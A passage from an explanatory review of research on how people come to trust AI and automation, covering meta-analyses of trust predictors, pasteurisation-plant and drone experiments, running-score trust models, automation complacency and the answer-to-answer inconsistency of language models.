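Yu sorted AI systems into robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and "embedded" AI, which works in the background without an identity of its own. Yu did not break down the results for ability, benevolence and integrity this way. But among the studies that Yu could classify, embedded systems made up 17 of the 23 on users' experience with AI and 15 of the 18 on users' age. If the studies of benevolence have a similar mix, most of their participants were judging tools with no social role.

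Questionnaires designed to measure trust in people may also work poorly for software. A typical integrity item is "The AI is truthful in its dealing with me". The bookkeeper could easily answer the same question about an accountant. For an invoice sorter, she might take "truthful" to mean accurate and so rate its ability instead, or she might tick the middle box because the question makes no sense to her.

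*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of people's acceptance of AI, argues that people respond to AI differently depending on whether they see it as a tool or as an agent that acts on its own. It cites research in which people who saw an AI as an agent were more averse to betrayal and held it to a higher standard of trust. Character should therefore matter more when an AI seems to have aims.

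*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. In the usual version of the trust game, 400 US residents decided how many of ten tokens, worth a penny each, to send to another player, knowing that the experimenters would triple them. Some participants read that the other player was human, and others that it was an AI agent. They also read that the player was either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who "wants what's best for them", with a skill rating of 10/10 or 1/10 at the game.

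| Average tokens sent, out of 10 | Player wants what's best for the participant | Player wants what's best for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

Participants trusted a well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning human, but a selfish AI much less than a selfish human. They sent 2.85 more tokens to a well-meaning AI than to a selfish one, almost twice the difference for humans. High skill added only 0.67 tokens on average, and this effect did not differ significantly between humans and AI. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth for AI.

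The game's design probably favoured intentions, though. The experimenters tripled the tokens whatever the other player's skill, so a skilled player was no more use to the participant than an unskilled one, and might even be better at keeping the money. Telling participants that the player was selfish, however, was close to telling them that few tokens would come back. Competence matters more for a tax question, because a well-meaning assistant that knows no tax law will still get the answer wrong. So although the experiment is good evidence that people care about an AI's aims when they believe it has some, it is weak evidence that competence matters little.

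How human a system seems may also affect the ranking. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, described an experiment in which warmth produced more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while the reverse was true for machine-like ones. The large lead that ability had in Yu's data may therefore be typical of machine-like systems, and the lead may be smaller for AI that behaves more like a person.

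### How the research method changes the result

The correlation of 0.70 is for *perceived* ability. Yu has a separate category for the AI's performance, which includes its accuracy and quality as well as how useful people find it. Across 68 studies with 24,906 people, performance had a corrected correlation with trust of only 0.24, which varied with how researchers designed the study and measured trust.

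| Studies of AI performance and trust | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational studies | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 38 |
| Experimental studies | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 29 |
| Trust measured as an attitude | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.38 | 42 |
| Trust measured as an intention | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.41 | 8 |
| Trust measured as behaviour | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 13 |

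In an experiment, researchers might give half the participants an accurate system and the other half an inaccurate one, then compare how much each group trusts its system. With this design, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a difference in trust of about 0.3 standard deviations, and the correlational figure of 0.36 to nearly 0.8.

Part of this gap probably comes from asking people about competence and trust in the same questionnaire. A good or bad mood can push both answers in the same direction, as it can when employees rate a boss.

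A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Say that a fifth of the variation in both ratings comes from a general mood of this kind, and that the rest of the variation in each has a true correlation of 0.5 with the other. The observed correlation will be

(0.8 × 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.6.

Correcting for measurement error won't remove the extra 0.1, because the correction relies on reliability statistics. These measure how closely a person's answers agree with one another, and a mood that affects every answer makes them agree more.

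Similar wording adds to the problem, and some surveys define trust to include competence. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of public views of AI, calculated a trust score by averaging answers about whether AI would be accurate, have a positive effect on most people and be safe to use. Even if those three answers were unrelated and varied equally, each would correlate at 0.58 with the average because it makes up a third of it. The survey also measured how willing people were to rely on AI's information and depend on its decisions. The paper calls this willingness to adopt AI, but it is close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by trust.

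Yu also found scales that combine an item about whether the AI seems reliable with one about whether the person could trust it as a co-worker. This matters for the 0.70 correlation for perceived ability, because Yu's figures for ability, benevolence and integrity all describe trust as an attitude. The correlation between this attitude and trusting behaviour was only 0.26 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.48). If perceived ability affected behaviour only by changing attitudes, its correlation with behaviour would be about 0.70 × 0.26, or 0.18.

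Experiments can also understate the importance of performance. Participants who use a system for twenty minutes may not notice that it is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, and a difference they don't notice can't change their trust. A study's realism may also affect its results. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of consumers' resistance to AI, found that effects became smaller as studies came closer to real conditions.

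There is also some doubt about whether the differences in the table are real. The confidence intervals for correlational and experimental studies don't overlap, but Yu ran formal tests and found no significant effect of study design or trust measure on the correlation between performance and trust. This may be because the tests gave small studies more weight than the averages did. The same pattern was stronger for users' experience with AI, which had a correlation with trust of 0.47 in correlational studies and 0.09 in experimental ones. This difference was statistically significant.

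### Social influence, attitudes and transparency

Competence has some close rivals in Yu's data.

| Predictor of trust in AI | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 8 |
| Attitude to technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 8 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 9 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 23 |
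| Anthropomorphism | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 27 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 66 |
| General disposition to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 | 12 |

Attitude to technology includes a liking for gadgets and a willingness to try new ones. Its average correlation with trust is high, but the eight studies disagree so much that the average is hard to use. Yu estimates that the true correlation ranges from 0.18 to 1.11 across settings, but the top of that range is impossible because a correlation can't be greater than 1.

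Social influence is the belief that people who matter to you think you should use the AI. The bookkeeper might trust her assistant partly because her boss recommended it, which is a sensible reason if the boss has tested the software but not if the boss has only seen an advertisement. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already trust a system may assume that others approve of it. Social influence predicts trust almost as strongly as perceived ability does, though asking everything in one questionnaire may inflate both associations.

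Transparency, meaning how clearly users can see how an AI reaches its results, may look weak by comparison because 61 of its 66 studies were experiments, which tend to give lower correlations. In experiments alone, transparency correlated with trust at 0.25, compared with 0.15 for performance. Showing people how a system works may therefore increase trust at least as much as making it work better. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, also found a moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust.

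People's trust in an AI can still be undeserved. Yu pooled four studies from two articles and found that people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse at the task (a correlation of −0.38). In one of the articles, participants planned nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow its wrong predictions. Trust would presumably have helped them if the AI had been right more often.

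Behavioural consistency and value alignment have no clear place in this ranking. Yu counted consistent behaviour over time as part of performance, so there is no separate figure for it. The closest category to value alignment is similarity between the user and the AI, which covers things as different as a shared strategy and a similar voice. Its average correlation was 0.46, but with only four studies, the confidence interval (−0.32 to 1.25) is too wide to be informative.

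### Chatbots and language models

In more recent research on conversational AI, competence has a smaller lead over other predictors of trust, or none. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, pooled 65 articles on AI assistants, with a combined sample of 44,803. They searched for studies up to July 2024 and included generative AI. Trust had a correlation of 0.43 with performance and 0.42 with perceived usefulness. The correlations were similar for social influence (0.45) and social presence (0.44), which is the feeling of dealing with a social being.

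These figures are not strictly comparable with Yu's. Where a study gave no correlation, Zhang and colleagues estimated one from other statistics, including regression weights, which vary with the other variables the original researchers included. They also did not measure benevolence and integrity separately, so we can't tell from their results whether character matters less for trust in AI.

They did find that the importance of competence depends on what people use the assistant for. Performance had a correlation of 0.58 with trust in practical settings such as healthcare and finance, but 0.29 where people used assistants for shopping or entertainment. Anthropomorphism showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of 0.16 in practical settings and 0.35 in the others. Performance also correlated more strongly with trust in studies from countries the researchers classed as Eastern, such as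 China, Japan and India (0.49), than in those classed as Western (0.23).

*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies in a single statistical model. People who expected an AI to be useful and perform well tended to be more accepting of it, and trust and attitudes mediated this link. This fits the view that perceived competence leads to use partly by building trust, but it doesn't show how competence compares with good character.

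Language models are the largest gap in this evidence. Yu's search ended too early to include much research on them, Atf and Lewis focused on non-generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues did not report separate results for language-model assistants. Opinions of AI are also changing. Li and colleagues found that people's reluctance to accept AI was small and shrinking, and *Not all AI is created equal* found that consumers' bias against AI when judging its competence had almost vanished in the most recent studies. If nearly everyone comes to see these systems as competent, competence ratings will vary less and may predict trust less well than they did in Yu's data.

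The bookkeeper's assistant also falls between the categories that researchers have compared. She uses it for practical work, where Zhang and colleagues found that performance mattered most. But it talks like a person and recommends its maker's products, which gives her more reason to wonder about its aims than an invoice sorter would.

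## Perceived competence: how successes and errors become trust

A system's accuracy affects trust only after a user notices that an answer was right or wrong and decides what that implies about the system. The bookkeeper would have counted one of the assistant's wrong tax answers as a success if the client hadn't complained about it.

### Experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray published the first detailed measurements of this process in 1992. They asked people to run a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials over three days. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could set each to automatic or manual. After every trial, operators rated their trust from 1 to 10. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and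 fell a long way after each fault.

Lee and Moray summarised the ratings in an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write as

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t).

T(t) is trust on the current trial and T(t−1) is trust on the previous trial. P is performance, measured as the plant's output divided by its input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, the three φ terms set how much of the previous trial carries over, and a(t) is random noise.

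The carry-over means that one fault lowers trust for some time. If φ₁ is 0.7 and a fault lowers trust by two points, then, ignoring the other terms, trust will still be 1.4 points lower one trial later, about 1.0 lower after two trials and 0.7 lower after three. This fits the ratings, since *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

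Faults have their own term in the equation, so they can reduce trust even when output doesn't suffer. Muir and Moray (1996) found this in *Trust in automation. Part II*, which used a similar simulation of a milk plant. Operators controlled the milk's flow and temperature to pasteurise as much as possible. Milk that was too cool went round again, and milk that was too hot burned and went to waste. The experimenters made the automatic pump obey commands exactly, miss them by a constant amount or miss them by a varying amount, and they varied the accuracy of the pump's display in the same three ways.

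Any sign of incompetence in the pump significantly reduced trust, even errors that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators trusted an exact pump most and a pump with varying errors least. Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to its other functions, but not to separate components of the plant. Similarly, the bookkeeper's doubts about the assistant's tax work could make her trust its invoice sorting less if she thinks of the assistant as one component, but might not if separate programs did the two jobs.

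Muir and Moray concluded that trust depended mainly on perceived competence. They had only six operators, all male engineering students, and a later replication seems at first to contradict them. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, rebuilt the plant and tested students in Japan. Jieun Lee (2020) gives fuller figures in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Among the nine students with usable data, ratings of the pump's "responsibility" accounted for 76% of the variation in trust and ratings of its competence for 62%. In a second replication, with engineering students of both sexes, responsibility was again the stronger predictor.

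Most of the disagreement disappears once the wording of the questions is considered. The competence item was about how far the pump performed "its function properly", the responsibility item was about how far it performed "the task it was designed to do", and answers to the two correlated at 0.79. Both questions are about whether the pump does its job, so the replications still support the view that trust in this kind of machine depends on perceived competence. They do count against Muir and Moray's other finding, that faith in the machine comes first, because dependability was the best predictor throughout the first replication.

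Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation offers no reason why trust should be a simple sum of its terms, and that using it elsewhere requires new definitions of performance and faults. The rating instructions may also have strengthened the link between trust and performance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that Lee and Moray told operators they would be assessing "the plant's performance", with trust as one of four criteria.

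### Trust as a running score

A simpler model treats trust as a running score of successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) sets trust equal to a/(a + b), where a is the evidence in the system's favour and b is the evidence against it. The starting values of a and b represent what the user expects before seeing any results. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount, usually larger, to b.

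Suppose the bookkeeper starts with a = 8 and b = 2, a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 3.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| After six successes | 14 | 5 | 0.74 |
| After twelve successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

One wrong answer lowers her trust by 0.18, and she needs twelve right answers in a row to restore it. The number needed is the failure weight divided by the success weight, times a/b, which here is 3 × 4 = 12. If her trust had started at 0.90 (a = 9, b = 1), she would have needed 27.

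Experience makes trust steadier. With a = 80 and b = 20, trust is again 0.80, but one failure lowers it only to 0.78. She would still need twelve successes to make up the loss, because each success now raises the score less too.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that looked for threats. The drones were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation. Guo and Yang suggest that their model was more accurate partly because it allows trust to stabilise with experience, whereas in the older equation the hundredth failure has the same effect as the first.

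### Do people give failures extra weight?

Failures usually lower trust by more than successes raise it, but this alone doesn't prove that people weigh failures more heavily. When a system has a good record, its running score has more room to fall than to rise. With equal weights and trust at 0.75, a failure moves the score three times as far as a success. The early experiments can't separate this effect from a real bias, since Lee and Moray's operators saw only two faults in 50 experimental trials.

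Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with many more failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then 40 pairs of pictures, and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. Participants made a first choice, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

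| Person's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In like-for-like comparisons, bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. Giving good and bad advice equal weight would produce a similar ratio at these levels of trust.

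The final level of trust is more informative. With equal weights, the running score eventually matches the system's accuracy. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. All three figures are below the true accuracy, and the running score would match them only if failures counted between 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as successes. A ratio of 3, as in the bookkeeper's example, would have brought trust down to about 44, 57 and 75. This calculation is rough because it assumes that a rating of 57 means a 57% chance of being right and that people's starting expectations wear off within 40 trials. But when Guo and Yang fitted the model to each participant separately, they also found a larger weight on failures for most of them. Failures probably do count more than successes, though probably by less than the size of the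 drops suggests.

The model doesn't describe everyone. Guo and Yang found that some people's trust swung far more than it predicted, and four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout. The model also assumes that the system's ability never changes, that every result is simply right or wrong, and that the user finds out immediately. The bookkeeper's assistant fits none of these assumptions well. An update could improve it, an answer could be half right, and a mistake in a tax return might be discovered a year later.

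### Which errors do most damage?

Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment lost less trust after bad advice when they ignored it and got the answer right (−3.7) than when their final answer was wrong (−5.0), even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. The running score misses this difference because it counts every failure the same. Yang and colleagues call the effect outcome bias, meaning that people judge a decision by how things turned out. The bookkeeper may likewise lose less trust over a wrong tax answer she catches in time than over an identical one that leads to a fine.

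People also seem to compare the system with themselves. Good advice raised trust more when the person had first chosen wrongly (+1.9) than when they had chosen correctly (+1.2). Bad advice lowered trust more when the person had first chosen correctly (−5.0) than when they had chosen wrongly (−4.2), but this difference could have been due to chance.

For this reason, an error on an easy task should be especially damaging to trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite an experiment by Madhavan and others in which operators lost more trust in automation that failed on easy tasks than in automation that failed on difficult ones. People can reasonably infer that a system that fails at something simple will struggle with something hard, but the inference is less reliable for software than for people, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a program, and vice versa. If the assistant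 adds up a column of figures wrongly, the bookkeeper may stop trusting it on depreciation rules, which it might apply correctly.

The timing of errors matters too, although in the running score the order of successes and failures doesn't change the final level of trust. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested the effect of order by showing 111 people the same 40 pictures of insects and spiders, each with a label supposedly produced by an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it.

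Among the people who knew insects, those who saw the errors first trusted the system much less on average. Their trust began low and barely rose, even though every label in the last part of the session was correct. One of them noticed the improvement but said the earlier "misidentifications it made were too scandalous". People who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost some of it as the errors appeared. At the end they also estimated the system's accuracy higher than the other group did, although both groups had seen the same labels.

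Starting from a = 8 and b = 2, the running score would finish at 0.29 in either order. The experiment therefore shows that first impressions can affect how people interpret later results, an effect the model leaves out. Real systems rarely make all their mistakes in one block, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because its participants had to look at all 40 pictures. A bookkeeper who sees five bad answers on the first day can cancel the trial and never see the good ones.

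Researchers have less evidence on how serious an error has to be before it changes trust. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) noted that little was yet known about the effects of either severity or timing, and tested both with 364 people, using examples from military security and social media.

### Users who cannot check the answers

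The order of the labels made no significant difference for the novices in Nourani and colleagues' experiment. They trusted the system more than the knowledgeable participants did and overestimated its accuracy in both conditions, probably because they didn't recognise many of the errors. Nobody told them which labels were wrong, and someone who can't tell similar butterflies apart is unlikely to notice when one is mislabelled.

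If a system is right 80% of the time and the user notices only half of its mistakes, it will appear to be right 90% of the time. In the running score, with failures counting three times as much as successes, trust would then settle at 0.75, instead of the 0.57 it would reach if the user noticed every mistake.

Trust can also stop people from looking for errors. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found the same pattern. If the bookkeeper stops reviewing invoices because the first two hundred were correct, she will miss the errors that would have given her a reason to start again. Her trust may remain steady for months without any new evidence.

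Users who can judge an answer may test it against their own opinion. *‘Just like I thought’*, a study of front-line public officials, found that they trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. This is a fair way for a competent official to spot errors, but it also means that the system loses trust when it is right and the official is wrong, which is when its advice would be most useful.

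### Advertised accuracy and persuasive wording

People often have a view of a system's accuracy before using it, because its maker has published a figure or a colleague has recommended it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which participants relied more on advice from systems with higher accuracy, whether the experimenters had described that accuracy or participants had observed it.

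A published accuracy figure can be used to set the starting values in the running score. Suppose one user hears that a system is 95% accurate and starts with a = 19 and b = 1, while another hears 60% and starts with a = 12 and b = 8. The system is actually right 80% of the time, and for simplicity both users weigh successes and failures equally. After 20 tasks, their trust would be 0.88 and 0.70. After 200 tasks, it would be 0.81 and 0.78. By this calculation, an exaggerated claim has most of its effect in the first few weeks, when the user is deciding whether to buy. The effect could last much longer if users can't see the errors, because they would have no evidence to correct their trust.

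In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with the help of an AI model. The model had either high or low accuracy, and its explanations were either human-like or of another kind. Participants trusted the accurate model significantly more. Over the 20 cases, their stated trust in it rose, while their behavioural trust held steady.

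Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they increased trust in the accurate model. This is mildly reassuring, because they did not make people trust the inaccurate model more. But it is an early result from one task, and participants could only have learned how inaccurate the model was by working through the cases. Kahr's later doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), covers further experiments and concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time. It also concludes that some first experiences anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely on a system too much or too little for a while.

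The novices in Nourani and colleagues' experiment trusted a bad classifier, whereas earlier research had found that good explanations could not trick users into doing so. Nourani and colleagues attributed the difference to the novices' lack of knowledge. The classifier's pictures came with highlights, made by an entomologist, of the parts of each animal that an expert would use to identify it. The experiment had no group without highlights, so we can't tell how much of the novices' trust came from these explanations.

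A conversation with a language model gives users much more to judge it by than a label or a highlighted picture. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* notes that users may learn more about what the assistant knows, or rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority may win them over. Earlier experiments had mostly restricted advice to fixed formats such as a yes-or-no cue or a written explanation. As of November 2026, how people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations was still an open question, so the figures from pumps, drones and picture tests may not apply to chatbots.

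Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports on court filings that contain invented precedents, and observes that AI can produce realistic but false answers in a way that people seldom do. Fluency is some evidence of a human adviser's knowledge, because someone who doesn't know the law usually hesitates or gets the terms wrong. But a language model can write an invented case as confidently as a real one. Unlike the novices with the insects, the lawyers could in principle check the answers, but checking takes time, and nothing in a well-written answer shows that it needs checking.

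### Why people avoid some algorithms and prefer others

Two well-known findings seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to favour a human over it. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

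Perceived competence explains much of why people sometimes prefer a computer's advice and sometimes don't. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that the better people believe an adviser is at the task, the more they use its advice, whether the adviser is a human or an AI. Once they decide to use the advice, they incorporate both kinds in much the same way. People who have seen no errors may prefer a computer's advice because they assume it is very good at estimating things, but watching it fail gives them a reason to think less of it.

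Trust may fall further after an error when expectations are high. Alan Wagner, an aerospace engineer quoted by Scientific American, says that people tend to believe machines "don't break and are infallible". Suppose someone's trust starts at 0.95 for a program (a = 9.5, b = 0.5) and 0.80 for a human adviser (a = 8, b = 2), and each then makes one mistake with a weight of 3. Trust in the program falls by 0.22, to 0.73, and trust in the human falls by 0.18, to 0.62. The program would need 57 successes to return to its starting level, and the human would need 12.

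But trust in the program is still higher, so disappointed expectations can't be the whole explanation for people who switch to the human. The program's mistake would need a weight of about 5.5 for trust in it to fall below trust in the human. Nourani and colleagues cite research that gives some support to the idea that a program's mistakes weigh more than a human's. In that research, people forgave other humans more readily than machines after a breach of trust. This may be because people expect a human to learn from a mistake and a program to repeat it. Apologies and other attempts at repair may therefore work differently for humans and machines.

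Whether people use an algorithm also depends on the alternative, particularly when that is their own judgement. In John Lee's experiments, operators' trust and their confidence in their own manual control, together with their individual biases, accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. In Gao and Lee's later model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence, so two people who trust a system equally can make opposite choices. If both rate their trust at 0.7, a novice whose self-confidence is 0.4 will use the system and an expert whose self-confidence is 0.9 will not.

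Self-confidence may also help explain why participants used the automatic pump more in the first replication than in Muir and Moray's original experiment in the 1980s. The original operators kept the pump on automatic for about 12% of the time, while the Japanese students in the replication did so for 64%. Jieun Lee suggests that the students found manual control difficult and expected the automatic pump to earn them better scores, though they had also grown up with far more automation. In the replication, trust correlated at only 0.31 with use of the automatic pump. Some students may have left it on without trusting it much because they trusted themselves even less.

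## Behavioural consistency: predictable conduct, contradictions and changed models

Accuracy measures how often a system is right, but not how its mistakes are spread out. A user may be able to plan around one program's mistakes but not another's, even if both make the same number. "Consistency" can have at least four senses here, and a system can be consistent in one sense but not the others.

| Kind of consistency | What stays the same | A lapse the bookkeeper might notice |
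|---|---|---|
| Stable error rate | How often the system fails, and on what kind of task | Invoice errors jump from one in fifty to one in ten |
| Repeatability | The answer to a question asked again | Different answers on depreciation on Monday and Thursday |
| Internal agreement | The claims made within one answer | A reply calls an expense deductible, then cites a rule against deducting it |
| Stable character | Tone and working habits after an update | The assistant used to ask before deleting duplicates and now deletes them |

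In research on leaders, consistency mostly meant keeping one's word, which Simons and colleagues found to be closely linked with trust. Software itself makes few promises, so studies of machines have looked instead at predictable conduct, contradictions and changes to the model.

### Two programs with the same accuracy

Suppose two programs each process 1,000 invoices a month and get 950 right. Program A fails only on the 50 invoices in foreign currencies, while Program B's 50 errors are random.

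A bookkeeper who knows A's weakness can check the 50 foreign invoices and catch every error. If she checks 50 of B's invoices, she will catch two or three errors on average and miss the other 47 or so. To be sure of catching them all, she would have to check all 1,000.

Guo and Yang's running score would rate both programs as equally trustworthy, because it counts only successes and failures. But A's consistency lets her trust it for one job and not for another. She therefore has good reason to leave 950 of A's invoices unchecked, though she has no such reason for any particular invoice from B.

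This only helps if she knows the pattern. If she doesn't, A could be worse than B, because A's errors might all affect one overseas supplier and run in the same direction, while B's overpayments and underpayments would partly cancel out.

There is slight evidence that people trust a machine more when its faults are predictable. Muir and Moray's six milk-plant operators trusted a pump with constant errors more than one with varying errors. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 5% too little by setting it slightly higher.

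### Steady automation and missed failures

A machine's steady record can also make people less likely to notice its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy on 24 participants, describes the main design in detail.

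Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges in every ten-minute block. The system corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The automation caught about 72% of the faults on average in both groups, so the groups differed in how consistently it performed.

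The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people with constant automation caught significantly fewer of the faults that the automation missed. After the fourth block, people with alternating automation were catching more than 80% of these faults. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a complete breakdown. The constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

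Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that people form when they first meet something and that routine reinforces. People who see automation perform the same way block after block make up their minds about it early and stop watching it closely, whereas they keep reassessing it if its performance keeps changing.

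This explanation fits the idea that consistent behaviour maintains trust but makes people miss failures, though the experiment measured how many faults people caught, not how much they trusted the automation. Trust alone also doesn't easily explain one result. People whose automation caught only 56% of the faults were no more watchful than those whose automation caught 87.5%, even though they had much more reason to doubt it. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a real difference, or routine may dull attention even when people don't think much of the system.

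The effect also appears only when people have something else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants whose only task was watching the gauges detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The danger is therefore greatest for someone like the bookkeeper, who uses the assistant to free time for other work.

The 1992 report suggested that the same complacency could be a problem with automation that is 99% reliable or better, although the experiment did not test this. The suggestion is plausible because a system that rarely fails gives users few reminders to check it. If the bookkeeper has learned that program A fails only on foreign invoices, she may take months to notice that it has started to fail on domestic ones.

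### Different answers to the same question

Older automation usually did the same thing each time it received the same input. A language model generates text by sampling partly at random from likely words, so it can give different answers to the same question. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. This was still a problem in November 2026, when *One Run Is Not Enough* ran each of its data-science prompts through language models about 100 times and found patterns of instability that a single run would have missed.

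*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the security questions people ask language models, found that a model could give high-quality answers that still differed from one run to the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reviews studies from medicine, education and software engineering that found only a weak correlation between correctness and consistency.

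Two models can each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but differ in consistency. A fixed model always gets the same 80 out of 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong, while a variable model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked.

A user who asks the fixed model everything twice will never see it change its answer. The variable model will give matching answers only when it is right both times or wrong both times, which happens

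(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68% of the time.

The variable model will therefore contradict itself on about a third of the questions, and most people would probably trust it less. But asking it twice helps the user judge whether an answer is right. Its two answers match on 68% of the questions and are both right on 64%, so matching answers are right 94% of the time. The fixed model's matching answers are still right only 80% of the time, so its mistakes are harder to find even though it looks more dependable.

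Real models fall between these two, and most users would not learn which they were dealing with, because they ask a question once and act on the answer. The bookkeeper happened to ask about depreciation again, and only then found out that her assistant's advice varied. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* points out that people on an online forum can challenge and correct one another's advice, whereas someone using a chatbot usually sees its answer alone. Conflicting advice across sessions could confuse users and lead them to take worse precautions.

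### Contradictions within one answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how people respond to contradictions within a single answer. They first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Some participants noticed contradictions within a reply or changes in the answer between replies, and they often asked more questions to settle the matter. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 and later 2006 as the year Tesla's first car came out, and the participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

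The main experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI model called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Theta was wrong half the time, and nobody told the participants which answers were wrong. Reliance meant giving the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's wrong answers | Participants who agreed | Participants who answered correctly |
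|---|---|---|
| With a consistent explanation | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| With a contradictory explanation | 69.7% | 30.3% |

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained contradictions, but about seven in ten still accepted them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, about 73% agreed. A consistent explanation therefore made a wrong answer more convincing than no explanation did, while a contradictory one made little difference.

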